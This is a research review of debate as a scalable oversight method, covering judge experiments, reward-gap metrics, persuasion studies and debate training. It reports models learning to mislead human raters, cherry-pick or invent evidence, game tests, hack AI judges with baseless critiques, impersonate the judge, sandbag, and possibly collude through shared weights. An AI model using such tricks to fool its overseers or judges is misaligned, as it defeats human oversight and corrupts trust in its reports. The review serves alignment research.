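GPT-4-Turbo reached 92.5 percent accuracy when it could read the story, so debate closed about 60 percent of the gap between judging without the text and judging with it. The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 21 judges, 47 questions and 953 verdicts. The 60 percent accuracy for people without help comes from a separate set of 24 questions. People were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters.

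People were less accurate when judging debates between two lower-rated debaters than when judging the GPT-4-Turbo debates, which suggests that the trend applies to human judges too. But the two weaker debaters produced very similar results despite being 139 Elo points apart, so ratings based on model judges are only a rough guide to what persuades people.

The choice of language model affected a debater's rating more than selection did. GPT-4-Turbo is more capable than GPT-3.5-Turbo in many ways, and it also used more genuine quotations. The rise in accuracy with debater rating is therefore partly due to differences in reading ability. But accuracy also rose with more selection within a single model, so persuasion itself seems to have helped.

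Radhakrishnan, Kenton and colleagues, and Engels and colleagues saw little or no benefit from stronger debaters. Khan and colleagues themselves found no benefit from debate in early trials where GPT-4 debated before a weaker judge, Claude 2, and nothing was hidden from the judge. The result looks solid when the judge cannot see the text but quotations from it are verified, and fairly weak elsewhere.

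### Quotations without arguments

Khan and colleagues also ran the direct test that the earlier hidden-text experiments lacked. GPT-4-Turbo was much more accurate when they showed it only the quotations from both sides than when they showed it the full debates. It was less accurate with arguments alone than with the full debates, because a debater defending the wrong answer could invent things more easily.

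This is the best evidence so far that debate about hidden texts works mainly by retrieving the right passages. In this experiment, the prose around the quotations helped the dishonest side more than the honest side. Evidence from human judges also supports this explanation. Poor use of quotations by the honest debater contributed to 67 percent of the judges' wrong answers after a debate, and 81 percent of the judges who filled in a survey said they relied mostly on quotations. But nobody has tested human judges with quotations alone in this design.

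If debaters become more persuasive by choosing better quotations, they help the judge because the best quotations usually support the truth. On a task with nothing to quote, a debater would have to become more persuasive in some other way, which might not favour the truth as much.

### Why better consultants made judges worse

In consultancy, the trend ran the other way. As selection made consultants more convincing, judge accuracy fell.

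Part of this is arithmetic. Let a be the share of honest consultants the judge believes, and b the share of dishonest ones. With half of the consultants assigned the wrong answer,

win rate = (a + b)/2 and accuracy = (a + 1 − b)/2.

Since a can't exceed 1, accuracy can't exceed 1.5 minus the win rate once consultants win more than half the time. If they win 90 percent of the time, the judge is right at most 60 percent of the time. If they always win, accuracy is exactly 50 percent, and Khan and colleagues added that point to their data when fitting trend lines. Debate has no such limit, because one debater wins whenever the other loses.

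The model judge was also much too trusting. Its accuracy of 54 percent in consultancy was barely better than it would have achieved by believing every consultant. Khan and colleagues suspect that the judge deferred to the consultant, and found that its accuracy improved when it could ask questions for more rounds. The gap of 22 points between debate and consultancy with GPT-4-Turbo as judge therefore reflects that judge's credulity as much as the effect of debate. The gap of 10 points with human judges is better evidence that debate helps.

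One-sided optimisation can mislead people too, however. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on rewards that imitate human approval. One model answered QuALITY questions and defended its answers, and another wrote programs. The reward for the question-answering model came from a model of the human verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected in one version, and from general preferences between chatbot answers in another. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, since people checking programs tended to try only a few simple cases.

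Human raters then had 3 minutes to check each answer against the story and 10 minutes to check each program, which they could run. Approval rose by 6.0 to 9.4 points on QuALITY and 14.3 points on programs, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. Raters' acceptance of outputs that were wrong both before and after training rose by about 24 points on QuALITY and 18 points on programs. The trained models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to write wrong programs that passed the tests people were likely to try.

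Nobody had instructed these models to mislead anyone. The models were small and the raters were rushed, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. But the experiment shows that the fall in accuracy with better consultants isn't limited to one easily persuaded model. The experiment included no opponent to point out the invented evidence, so it doesn't show how much one would have helped.

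### How much more does honesty earn?

Judge accuracy is an awkward way to compare these protocols, because a judge who believes everything the system says still scores well when the system is usually right. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes measuring how much more reward a system gets for arguing for the truth than for a falsehood.

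Let p₁ be the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the system argues for it. Let p₂ be the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the system argues for that one instead. The reward gap, which they call the agent score difference, is

log p₁ − log p₂.

If the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the gap is zero, so the system has no incentive to be honest. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the gap is about 0.29.

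The two probabilities come from separate conversations in consultancy, so they needn't add up to 1. They do add up to 1 in a debate where identical debaters write simultaneously, because the transcript is the same whichever side the system is on. The reward gap and the judge's average probability on the truth then always rank protocols the same way. With consultancy, the two measures can disagree. If half of the consultants are honest, a judge with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 puts an average of 60 percent on the truth, and the reward gap is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A debate judge who also puts 60 percent on the truth rewards honesty more, with a gap of log 0.6 − log 0.4, or about 0.41.

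The measure also removes the need to decide how often a consultant is wrong, because the experimenter makes the system argue for each answer in turn and compares the rewards. This comparison is closer to what matters in training, where a model shifts towards whatever gets more reward.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and stronger models, some with calculators, were the debaters and consultants. Their version of the gap is based on squared errors and runs from −2 to 2.

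| What the judge gets | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the system earns reward for matching the judge's own view) | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate did best, but only slightly better than the judge alone. Consultancy did far worse than the judge alone. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think conversation makes this judge easier to manipulate, because a single argument with no questions did little harm. But the consultants were given different instructions from the other systems, including that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct, so conversation may not explain the whole difference.

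The reward gap in debate grew with the debaters' ability to win, as Khan and colleagues had found for judge accuracy. It also grew in the version with a single argument, so the trend may not require an opponent. Both findings are only suggestive because they come from 100 easy questions and one judge.

An average gap can also hide the cases that matter most. If honesty is the better strategy on 95 questions and lying is better on 5, the average looks excellent, but a model can still learn to lie on those 5. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the worst gaps as well. Any measure of this kind also relies on models that lie when an experimenter tells them to, and they may lie less skilfully than a model that lies without being told to.

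### Are models now too persuasive for people?

The models in the 2024 experiments were much less capable than current ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people. In its three experiments, persuaders tried to change people's opinions on British policy. There were 16,088 conversations, including some neutral chats for comparison. Models moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

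The models' advantage over human debaters came from writing more text, faster. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the humans took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the experimenters limited a model to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Persuaders who made more false claims hardly seemed more dishonest to listeners.

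These were one-sided conversations about policies with no right answer, so they can't show whether truth has an advantage in debate. They do suggest that a judge can't be relied on to filter out false claims without an opponent's help. They also make word limits seem more important. Khan and colleagues enforced limits because they had found that GPT-4-Turbo, as a judge, favoured longer arguments even when those were worse. Without limits, an honest debater might have to answer 37 claims, and refuting a claim usually takes longer than making it.

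*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured the truth advantage directly, on questions about physics, probability and logic. A persuader, either GPT-5 or another participant, tried to talk someone out of their answer in a chat of up to five minutes. In the last of five chats, human persuaders succeeded 65 percent of the time when arguing for the truth and 33 percent of the time when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded 78 percent of the time when arguing for the truth and 63 percent when arguing for a falsehood.

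Arguing for a true claim raised a human persuader's success rate by 32 points and GPT-5's by 15. The gap between these advantages was not significant (p = 0.271), and GPT-5's own advantage was only borderline significant (p = 0.06), so the study doesn't establish that models have a smaller truth advantage. The evidence is clearer that people are poor at defending what they don't believe. When human persuaders had to argue against their own initial answer, they succeeded 74 percent of the time if the assigned claim was true and 26 percent if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56 and 43 percent. Some of the human truth advantage may therefore come from people lying badly, which a capable model could avoid.

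The truth advantage also seems to depend on what the listener already knows. In the final chat of an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants discussed the questions they had been least confident about. The model, GPT-4.5, persuaded them 76 percent of the time with true claims and 82 percent with false ones, so truth gave it no advantage. This is worrying for oversight, because supervisors most need help on questions they know little about. But these results are for consultancy, and in a debate an opponent might supply the knowledge the listener lacks.

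Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, ran 192 debates between people and models on a British political topic and measured persuasiveness separately from argument strength. Readers found the models more persuasive, but the models did substantially worse when a program decided the winner by formal rules of argumentation. A formally strong argument can still reach a false conclusion if it starts from a false premise. Even so, the result suggests that a judge who follows the structure of an argument might reward different debaters than one who goes by impression.

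### Selecting answers as well as arguments

In all of these studies, debaters defend claims assigned to them. In a 2026 post, the research group Arcadia Alignment instead let the system choose its own answer and measured answer accuracy. The group applied best-of-N selection to both sides of a debate between a proposer and a critic.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, then 50 critiques of each solution, and in some versions 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged whether the solution was right for every branch of this tree, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the score. The debaters' part cost about $500 per question.

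For each solution, the experimenters first apply the best-of-N formula to the critiques, with the ranking reversed because the critic's goal is to lower the judge's score. This gives each critique a probability, and the solution's new score is the average of the judge's scores weighted by these probabilities. They then apply the formula again to choose among solutions by their new scores.

Suppose a judge scores a solution after reading each of five critiques, and the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. With no selection, the solution's score is the average, 0.66. If the critic draws three critiques with replacement and keeps the most damaging, the score drops to 0.43 on average, mostly because of the one critique that convinced the judge. The drop moves a wrong solution down from near the top of the ranking if that critique is correct, but it does the same to a right solution if the critique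 is a false objection that sounds right.

The 28 tasks were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Arcadia Alignment picked them because Sonnet sometimes solved them but usually failed.

When the experimenters selected solutions by the judge's score with no critic, the proposer's accuracy on programming fell as its win rate rose, as in the ten-draw row of the example with five solutions. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy on programming and Lean. In the example, if a critic exposed the solution of rank 5 and moved it to the bottom, the two right solutions would be on top, and ten draws would yield a right one 99 percent of the time.

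Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles, but in the debates of Elasky and colleagues, speeches after the first critique changed almost nothing. One likely reason is that their critics could agree with the proposer, whereas Arcadia Alignment forbade the critic to concede. The judge has more use for a defence if the critic attacks every solution, including correct ones.

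On Lean, the rebuttal lowered accuracy and raised the win rate, which looks like judge hacking. The judge had to predict whether a computer would accept the proof, and a weak model may struggle to spot a broken step when a debater defends it confidently. Giving the proposer more room to think worked better than adding debate on Lean, but worse on the other two tasks.

### Does the critic have to be good at winning?

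Selecting the most damaging critiques or the best rebuttals made no measurable difference to answer accuracy on any of the three tasks. Almost all of the benefit came from having a critic at all.

This result fits poorly with the theory that debate works because each side is trying to win. But the unoptimised critic was stronger than it sounds, because its score for each solution was an average over 50 critiques, which smooths out a lot of the judge's noise. In a further analysis, reported in a follow-up comment on the post, averaging over more critiques helped a great deal, while picking the harshest helped only on programming with rebuttals. A system in training might see one critique per solution and get much less of this smoothing.

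The method also can't detect small gains. Stronger selection relies on fewer critiques from the pool, so the estimates get noisier just as the effect should get larger. On five of the ten programming problems, selecting the critic helped because the better critiques contained a concrete input on which the program failed. On another problem it hurt, because none of the critiques contained such an input, so selection could only favour the ones that sounded convincing.

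One of the successes is less reassuring on closer inspection. The program had to calculate the average number of random steps a walker needs to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. It used the formula NM(NM + N − 1), which matches the sample answer but is wrong in general. After reading a weak critique, which concluded that the formula fitted several small cases, the judge gave the program a 59 percent chance of being right. After a stronger critique, which stated that for two arms of length one the answer should be 4 and the formula gives 6, the judge put the chance at zero.

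The answer is 5. The walker reaches one end in the first step. From there, each two-step trip back through the centre has a one in two chance of reaching the other end, so reaching it takes four more steps on average. The critic was right that the program was wrong, but the judge accepted the critic's faulty arithmetic. Premise 1 requires the judge to be reliable on this kind of small claim. Here the error happened to support the right verdict, but a critic could use the same sort of error against a correct program.

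Arcadia Alignment present their method as a first test that takes little compute, and argue that a protocol which fails under best-of-N selection is unlikely to work in training. Passing is weaker evidence that a protocol will work, because best-of-N treats each question separately, so a debater can't find a trick on one question and reuse it on the next. Training changes the model's weights, which lets it learn such a trick and earn far more reward by fooling the judge on many different questions.

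## Training debaters against a fixed judge

To test premise 3, that training leads debaters to play honestly, experimenters must update the debaters' weights while keeping the judge fixed. Several groups have done this with language models. The debaters' proposed solutions have become more accurate, but the critics have mostly learned to attack whether or not anything is wrong.

### What a safety case needs from training

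Buhl and colleagues set out in detail what training would have to achieve. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. In their example, an AI company gives research tasks to an AI agent in an offline data centre. In perhaps 12 hours, the agent does work that would take people one or two weeks and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking data, so the developers use debate to train it to be honest.

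For this to work, training has to converge on good play. Buhl and colleagues want a proof that models with realistic computing budgets can play the game well, evidence that further training no longer improves the debaters, and a reason to think the debaters haven't settled on something worse than the honest equilibrium. They say their evidence that ordinary training can find this equilibrium is weak. It comes from games small enough to list every payoff in a table, and debates between language models are far too large for that. UK AISI, the British government institute behind the safety case, lists as an open question whether training reliably reaches equilibrium.

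An early attempt to train models in prover–estimator debate, the protocol envisioned in the safety case, went badly. In this protocol, a prover splits a claim into smaller claims and an estimator states how likely each one is to be true. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained both roles on QuALITY questions. They report that the models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. But the models had only about one billion parameters, and the estimator was trained to match labels from a larger model rather than to win. The results are therefore fairly weak evidence about the game itself and even weaker evidence about how large models would play it.

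The next obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately leaves some strategies untried. Buhl and colleagues want a guarantee that the debaters are not passing up large rewards, which they say nobody knows how to get. One of their ideas is to keep training one debater while the other stays frozen, and see whether the frozen one starts losing. Brown, Kirch and colleagues came closest to testing this requirement. They instructed debaters to underperform on one subject and found that training improved their performance more slowly on that subject than on others.

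Finally, the setting must be low-stakes, meaning that a few bad decisions can't do much damage. The developers keep training the agent while it works, which limits how long a new fault can last. Let ρ be the most value that any single decision can lose, and k the number of decisions between one round of retraining and the next. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, would be at most of order

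ρk√T.

If ρ is 1 and k is 10, the total loss over 10,000 decisions is on the order of 1,000 units, or a tenth of a unit per decision. Over a million decisions, it is on the order of 10,000 units, or a hundredth of a unit per decision, but the bound is useless if a single decision can lose everything.

The argument also assumes that serious sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent's error rate allows. Suppose that a run has 1,000 actions, sabotage takes ten bad ones, and the error rate is 0.1 percent, which is an average of one bad action per run. An agent could have that average by behaving perfectly in nine runs and taking ten bad actions in the tenth, which is enough for sabotage. The training experiments so far use stories, exam questions and mathematics problems, so they don't test this part of the safety case.

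### Preference training on hidden stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. They first trained the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from earlier experiments, because the untrained version agreed with consultants 72 percent of the time. They then kept the judge fixed.

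The debaters learned from pairs of speeches. At each turn the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's reward r was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end. Ordinary preference training records only which of two outputs was better. Arnesen and colleagues instead turned the two rewards into a target probability that speech 0 is better than speech 1,

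P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₀ − r₁))),

and trained the model to match it. If one speech leads to 70 percent confidence and the other to 50 percent, the target is about 80 percent. A difference of only 2 points gives a target of about 53 percent, so the model learns little from speeches that are almost equally good.

The model won 31 percent of its debates against other versions of itself before this training and 67 percent afterwards. When two copies of the final model debated each other, the judge was 4 points more accurate than with the starting model (p < 10⁻⁶). Training a second model as a consultant raised the judge's agreement with it from 36 to 50 percent but did not make the judge more accurate.

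Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger versions of consultancy to find out where the advantage of debate comes from. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads two separate consultancies, one for each answer, and the experimenters compare its confidence in them. If the judge is 80 percent confident in one consultant and 70 percent confident in the other, it is too trusting, but the comparison still yields an answer. In double consultancy, the judge sees both sets of speeches together, but neither consultant has seen the other's.

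| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and then compared | 72% |
| Two consultants, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate therefore appear before any rebuttals. The other two could come from rebuttals, but Arnesen and colleagues think they more likely come from how the models learned to argue. The trained debater quoted 96 percent more words from the story than the starting model did. The trained consultant quoted less, and 98 percent of the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. The debater's skills also transferred better to a judge it had not trained with. Across training, its win rates with the original judge and with an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultant. Training against an opponent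 seems to reduce the reward for tricks that work on only one judge.

This was the first experiment to show that training debaters can make a judge more accurate, but it provides little evidence about judges weaker than the debaters. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was far more capable than the debaters and lacked only access to the story. The debaters improved partly by quoting more of the story, as you'd expect if debate about hidden texts works mainly by showing the judge relevant passages. The experimenters also assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the training couldn't show whether a model would choose to give correct answers.

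### A critic that attacked every solution

Wells and colleagues (2026) let the system choose its answer and gave the judge the whole problem. A proposer wrote a solution to a competition mathematics problem, a critic assessed it, and the judge decided whether the solution was right. In a longer version, the proposer replied to the critic, and the critic then gave a final response. Qwen3-30B-A3B played both proposer and critic, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, Wells and colleagues also trained a proposer without a critic, and another whose reward came from the answer key.

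The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the answer key, as predicted. When Qwen3-30B-A3B itself was the judge, the methods hardly differed, probably because it could already recognise nearly every right solution.

In the longer version with the weak judge, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it began to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to write harsh and often baseless critiques, insisting that a solution was incomplete or not a proof. It also learned to agree with the proposer in its first speech and then denounce the solution in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. The critic learned these forms of judge hacking from the reward, without being instructed to use them.

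The proposer kept improving even while the judge was rejecting good work, probably because this kind of training compares each solution's reward with the average for other attempts at the same problem. Suppose half of the attempts are right, and the judge at first accepts 90 percent of right solutions and 40 percent of wrong ones. A right solution then earns 0.25 more than average. If a hostile critic drives the two rates down to 30 and 10 percent, a right solution still earns 0.1 more than average, so the proposer learns more slowly but in the same direction. It would stop learning only if the judge accepted right and wrong solutions equally often.

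Wells and colleagues blame two rules of the game. The critic speaks last, and it earns reward only when the judge rejects the solution, so it gains nothing by admitting that a solution is right. In the debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, both sides could state the same answer, so neither had to defend a falsehood. In this game, the critic can't win honestly when the solution is right, so even perfect training wouldn't make it honest.

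The researchers suggest penalizing critics whose objections the proposer can show to be baseless, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would make the game robust or only reveal another way to exploit it. The positive result is also tentative, because the main curves come from a single run of each method and the researchers put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic.

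### A larger experiment at Google DeepMind

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a more capable model on harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model acts as the judge and its verdicts provide the reward.

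One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67 percent of the held-out problems by itself. Alice's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon passed it. Both players could reason privately before writing, and the judge saw only what they chose to show.

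The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. In debate training, the experimenters used the answer key only to measure the results. They compared debate with a baseline in which the judge read Alice's solution without a critique, and with a ceiling run that rewarded Alice for matching the answer key.

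To follow the judge's quality during training, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let TP and FN be the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and let FP and TN be the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. Then

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. The table gives an invented example with 70 correct and 30 incorrect solutions.

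| Judge | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 80% | 0.52 |
| Fooled by Alice | 69 | 1 | 26 | 4 | 73% | 0.25 |
| Fooled by Bob | 25 | 45 | 1 | 29 | 54% | 0.34 |

The MCC in the first row is (60 × 20 − 10 × 10) / √(70 × 70 × 30 × 30) = 1,100 / 2,100, or 0.52. When Alice fools the judge, accuracy falls by only 7 points, because most of her solutions are right, but the MCC falls by half. The MCC also falls when Bob fools the judge into rejecting good solutions. Kenton and colleagues therefore count a falling MCC as reward hacking, whichever player causes it.

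### Debate kept the judge useful for longer

Without Bob, the MCC fell steadily. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then declined. With Bob, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7 percent with debate, 72.6 percent in the baseline and 77.3 percent with the answer key. The share of the gap that debate recovered is

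(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67,

or about 45 percent. This figure is rough. The published intervals suggest a gain of between about 0.7 and 3.5 points, which would be roughly 15 to 75 percent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent. The ceiling also comes from a single run.

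Kenton and colleagues argue that the plateau matters more than the higher peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and would probably keep training the baseline long after its accuracy starts to fall.

Slower training may explain part of the delay in hacking. For stability, the debate runs used a learning rate a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained Alice. A baseline that learned this slowly would also take longer to start hacking, so a baseline run at the lower rate would make a fairer comparison. But slower training doesn't explain everything, because Alice learned different habits in the two setups. In the baseline, she began inserting comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, in about 90 percent of solutions by 30 percent of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60 percent. The judge's written reasoning shrank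 from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but she didn't show the same hacking behaviours.

Kenton and colleagues also checked whether training had converged. Because the win rate can stay stable while both players change in step, they had each version of Alice play slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and the reverse. Alice seemed to stop improving about 40 percent of the way through training, and Bob after about 25 percent. They saw no clear cycles of the kind Irving and colleagues had imagined, in which debaters forget how to expose lies. This is the most direct evidence so far on convergence, but it doesn't show that the players had found the best possible play, and Alice's accuracy stayed below that achieved with the answer key.

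### Bob needs a word limit

These results depend on limiting Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding the limit. In early trials without a limit, his critiques kept getting longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, her reward no longer depends on being right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these trials.

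Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead players to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. Limits may not leave Bob enough room to explain a subtle error, though. The three limits gave similar results on these problems, but 150 words could be far too few for an objection to a long research paper. Even without an answer key, a developer could notice that Bob was dominating, because his win rate would be close to 100 percent.

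Even with limits, Bob wasn't honest. His default instructions called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions, which he did often early in training but rarely by the end. Some of his objections were about real gaps in Alice's reasoning, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. Runs with openly adversarial instructions ended in the same behaviour, which suggests that the reward mattered much more than the instructions.

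Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't see Bob's dishonesty as a failure in itself. The developer discards him after training and keeps only Alice's first response, so they want him to attack as hard as he can, like a lawyer who argues a case whatever the facts. They are less happy with his methods, which included bold type, capital letters and claims of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". In their view, premise 3 has to hold only for Alice. This seems reasonable as long as Bob's attacks work better on wrong solutions than on right ones. That depends on the judge, and a developer would have to keep checking it.

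### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems alone. Alice hacked this judge even faster in the baseline. A critique slowed the decline, and a rebuttal from Alice after the critique slowed it further. With both, Alice reached nearly the same accuracy under the weakened judge as under the normal judge with a critique alone. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge.

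This result is encouraging for debate because it suggests that the debaters' abilities can partly replace the judge's. It may also help explain why extra rounds made so little difference in experiments without training, where the judges could often check a critique themselves. But without a rebuttal, Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. When Alice could reply, she used bold type, capitals and accusations of her own. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after a rebuttal, perhaps because an invented quotation is easy to expose.

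The judge's task was also harder than debate theory requires, because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right rather than whether her reasoning was sound. If Bob exposes a flaw in her reasoning, her answer may still be right by luck, so the judge has to work out the answer itself, which is much harder than confirming the flaw.

### Debaters with instructions to mislead

In another test, the experimenters instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, with unexplained leaps and careless omissions, and in one case she wrote that she was "supposed to give a wrong answer". But training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy eventually peaked at about the same level as without it, both in the baseline and in debate. Debate again preserved the judge's quality better than the baseline did.

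In some runs with the weakened judge, Bob also had instructions to persuade the judge that wrong solutions were right and right ones wrong. Alice's accuracy still rose about as high as with ordinary instructions, but the judge did worse because Bob kept inventing errors in right solutions, which won him votes. The reward did train him to stop defending wrong solutions, since that lost him votes.

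Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. A model that follows an unhelpful instruction will probably drop it once training rewards that. The test would be much harder with a model that misleads people because of something it learned earlier and hides this during training.

### Bob can see the truth but struggles to convince the judge

Bob's reward stopped rising fairly early, so Kenton and colleagues checked whether he had reached the limit of his ability. They froze Alice and trained Bob with the answer key in two ways. When they rewarded him for correctly labelling her solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, he improved only slowly.

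The difficulty therefore seems to be in persuading the judge. Bob's arguments may have too little effect on the judge's verdict, or the judge's votes may be too noisy for Bob to learn which explanations work. Either would be a problem for premise 2, because having the right answer gives a debater no advantage if it can't convince the judge. In ordinary debate training, Bob never has to support a right solution and can win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, which appears to be easier to learn than explaining the truth.

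Two other attempts to simplify the judge's task did worse than the plain baseline. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, Alice hacked the judge faster. When Alice had to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and fell sooner.

### Why the three studies differ

| | Arnesen and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
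| Judge | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| What the judge lacks | The story | Ability | Ability |
| Who chooses the answer | Experimenters | Proposer | Proposer |
| Answer accuracy | Not measured | Rose | Rose, then held steady |
| Judge's quality | Rose by 4 points | Fell | Stable for much longer than in the baseline |

The judge improved only in the study where debaters could quote from a text and software could verify the quotations. Where the judge had to assess reasoning, at best it declined more slowly. The gains in answer accuracy are therefore better evidence that debate works as a training method than that it shows the judge what is true.

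The sharpest disagreement is between the two mathematics studies. Wells and colleagues report worsening judge hacking, while Kenton and colleagues report less of it. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model had almost mastered the easier problems before training, so Wells and colleagues had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues consider their own harder problems more realistic, because the model still had to learn both to solve them and to criticise solutions. The rules also differed. Wells and colleagues' longer game gave the critic the last word, whereas Kenton and colleagues limited Bob's words and, in some runs, let Alice reply. Since the unrestricted Bob also ruined the judge's performance, the two groups probably saw the same problem and only Kenton and colleagues had found a way to contain it. Carro and colleagues still describe preventing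 judge exploitation as an open challenge.

### Does the critic have to learn?

Kenton and colleagues concluded that training the critic, Bob, alongside Alice is essential, because preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than the baseline and sometimes did worse. Arcadia Alignment reached nearly the opposite conclusion using best-of-N selection, finding that a critic that follows its instructions is enough and that optimising it brings no measurable benefit.

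The most likely explanation is that training puts a different kind of pressure on Alice. Unlike a proposer under best-of-N, she can reuse a trick on thousands of problems, and a frozen critic will never learn to expose it. Kenton and colleagues have some evidence that such tricks transfer easily. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, skill at persuading the judge transferred to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. Arcadia Alignment accept that a trained critic might start to matter once the proposer has learned to exploit the frozen one.

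The critics also differed. Arcadia Alignment averaged the judge's scores over 50 critiques of each solution and forbade the critic to concede. In training, Alice usually faces a single critique, and Bob often conceded before he learned not to. A frozen Bob with the honest instructions might have kept conceding for the whole run. Bob's ability also matters, because Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. However, Arcadia Alignment's critics had to write without private reasoning, and some lost the judge's trust by listing several supposed flaws before they reached the real one. Selection among such critiques may understate how much a critic could gain from training.

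The evidence for both conclusions is thin. Kenton and colleagues base theirs on preliminary runs, and Arcadia Alignment say their method can't detect small gains from a better critic. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same proposer twice, once against a frozen critic and once against a learning one, with the same judge, instructions and word limit. The training would have to run long enough for the proposer to start exploiting the judge.

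### Shared weights and collusion

In all three studies, both debaters used the same weights. This keeps them about equally able, as premise 2 requires, and takes half the memory of two separate models. Bob and Alice still can't see each other's private reasoning. But because they share weights, Bob may well overlook the same errors as Alice, and training in one role may interfere with the other.

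Sharing weights also complicates the argument that only Alice matters. The developer discards Bob's speeches but deploys the weights that produced them, and those weights have been trained extensively in bluffing a judge. The model may bluff only when given Bob's instructions. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton's main reason for using debate is that bad behaviour rewarded in training can spread to a model's conduct elsewhere, and this worry applies to Bob as much as to Alice. Kenton and colleagues measured whether answers were right and left effects on deception and similar behaviour to future work.

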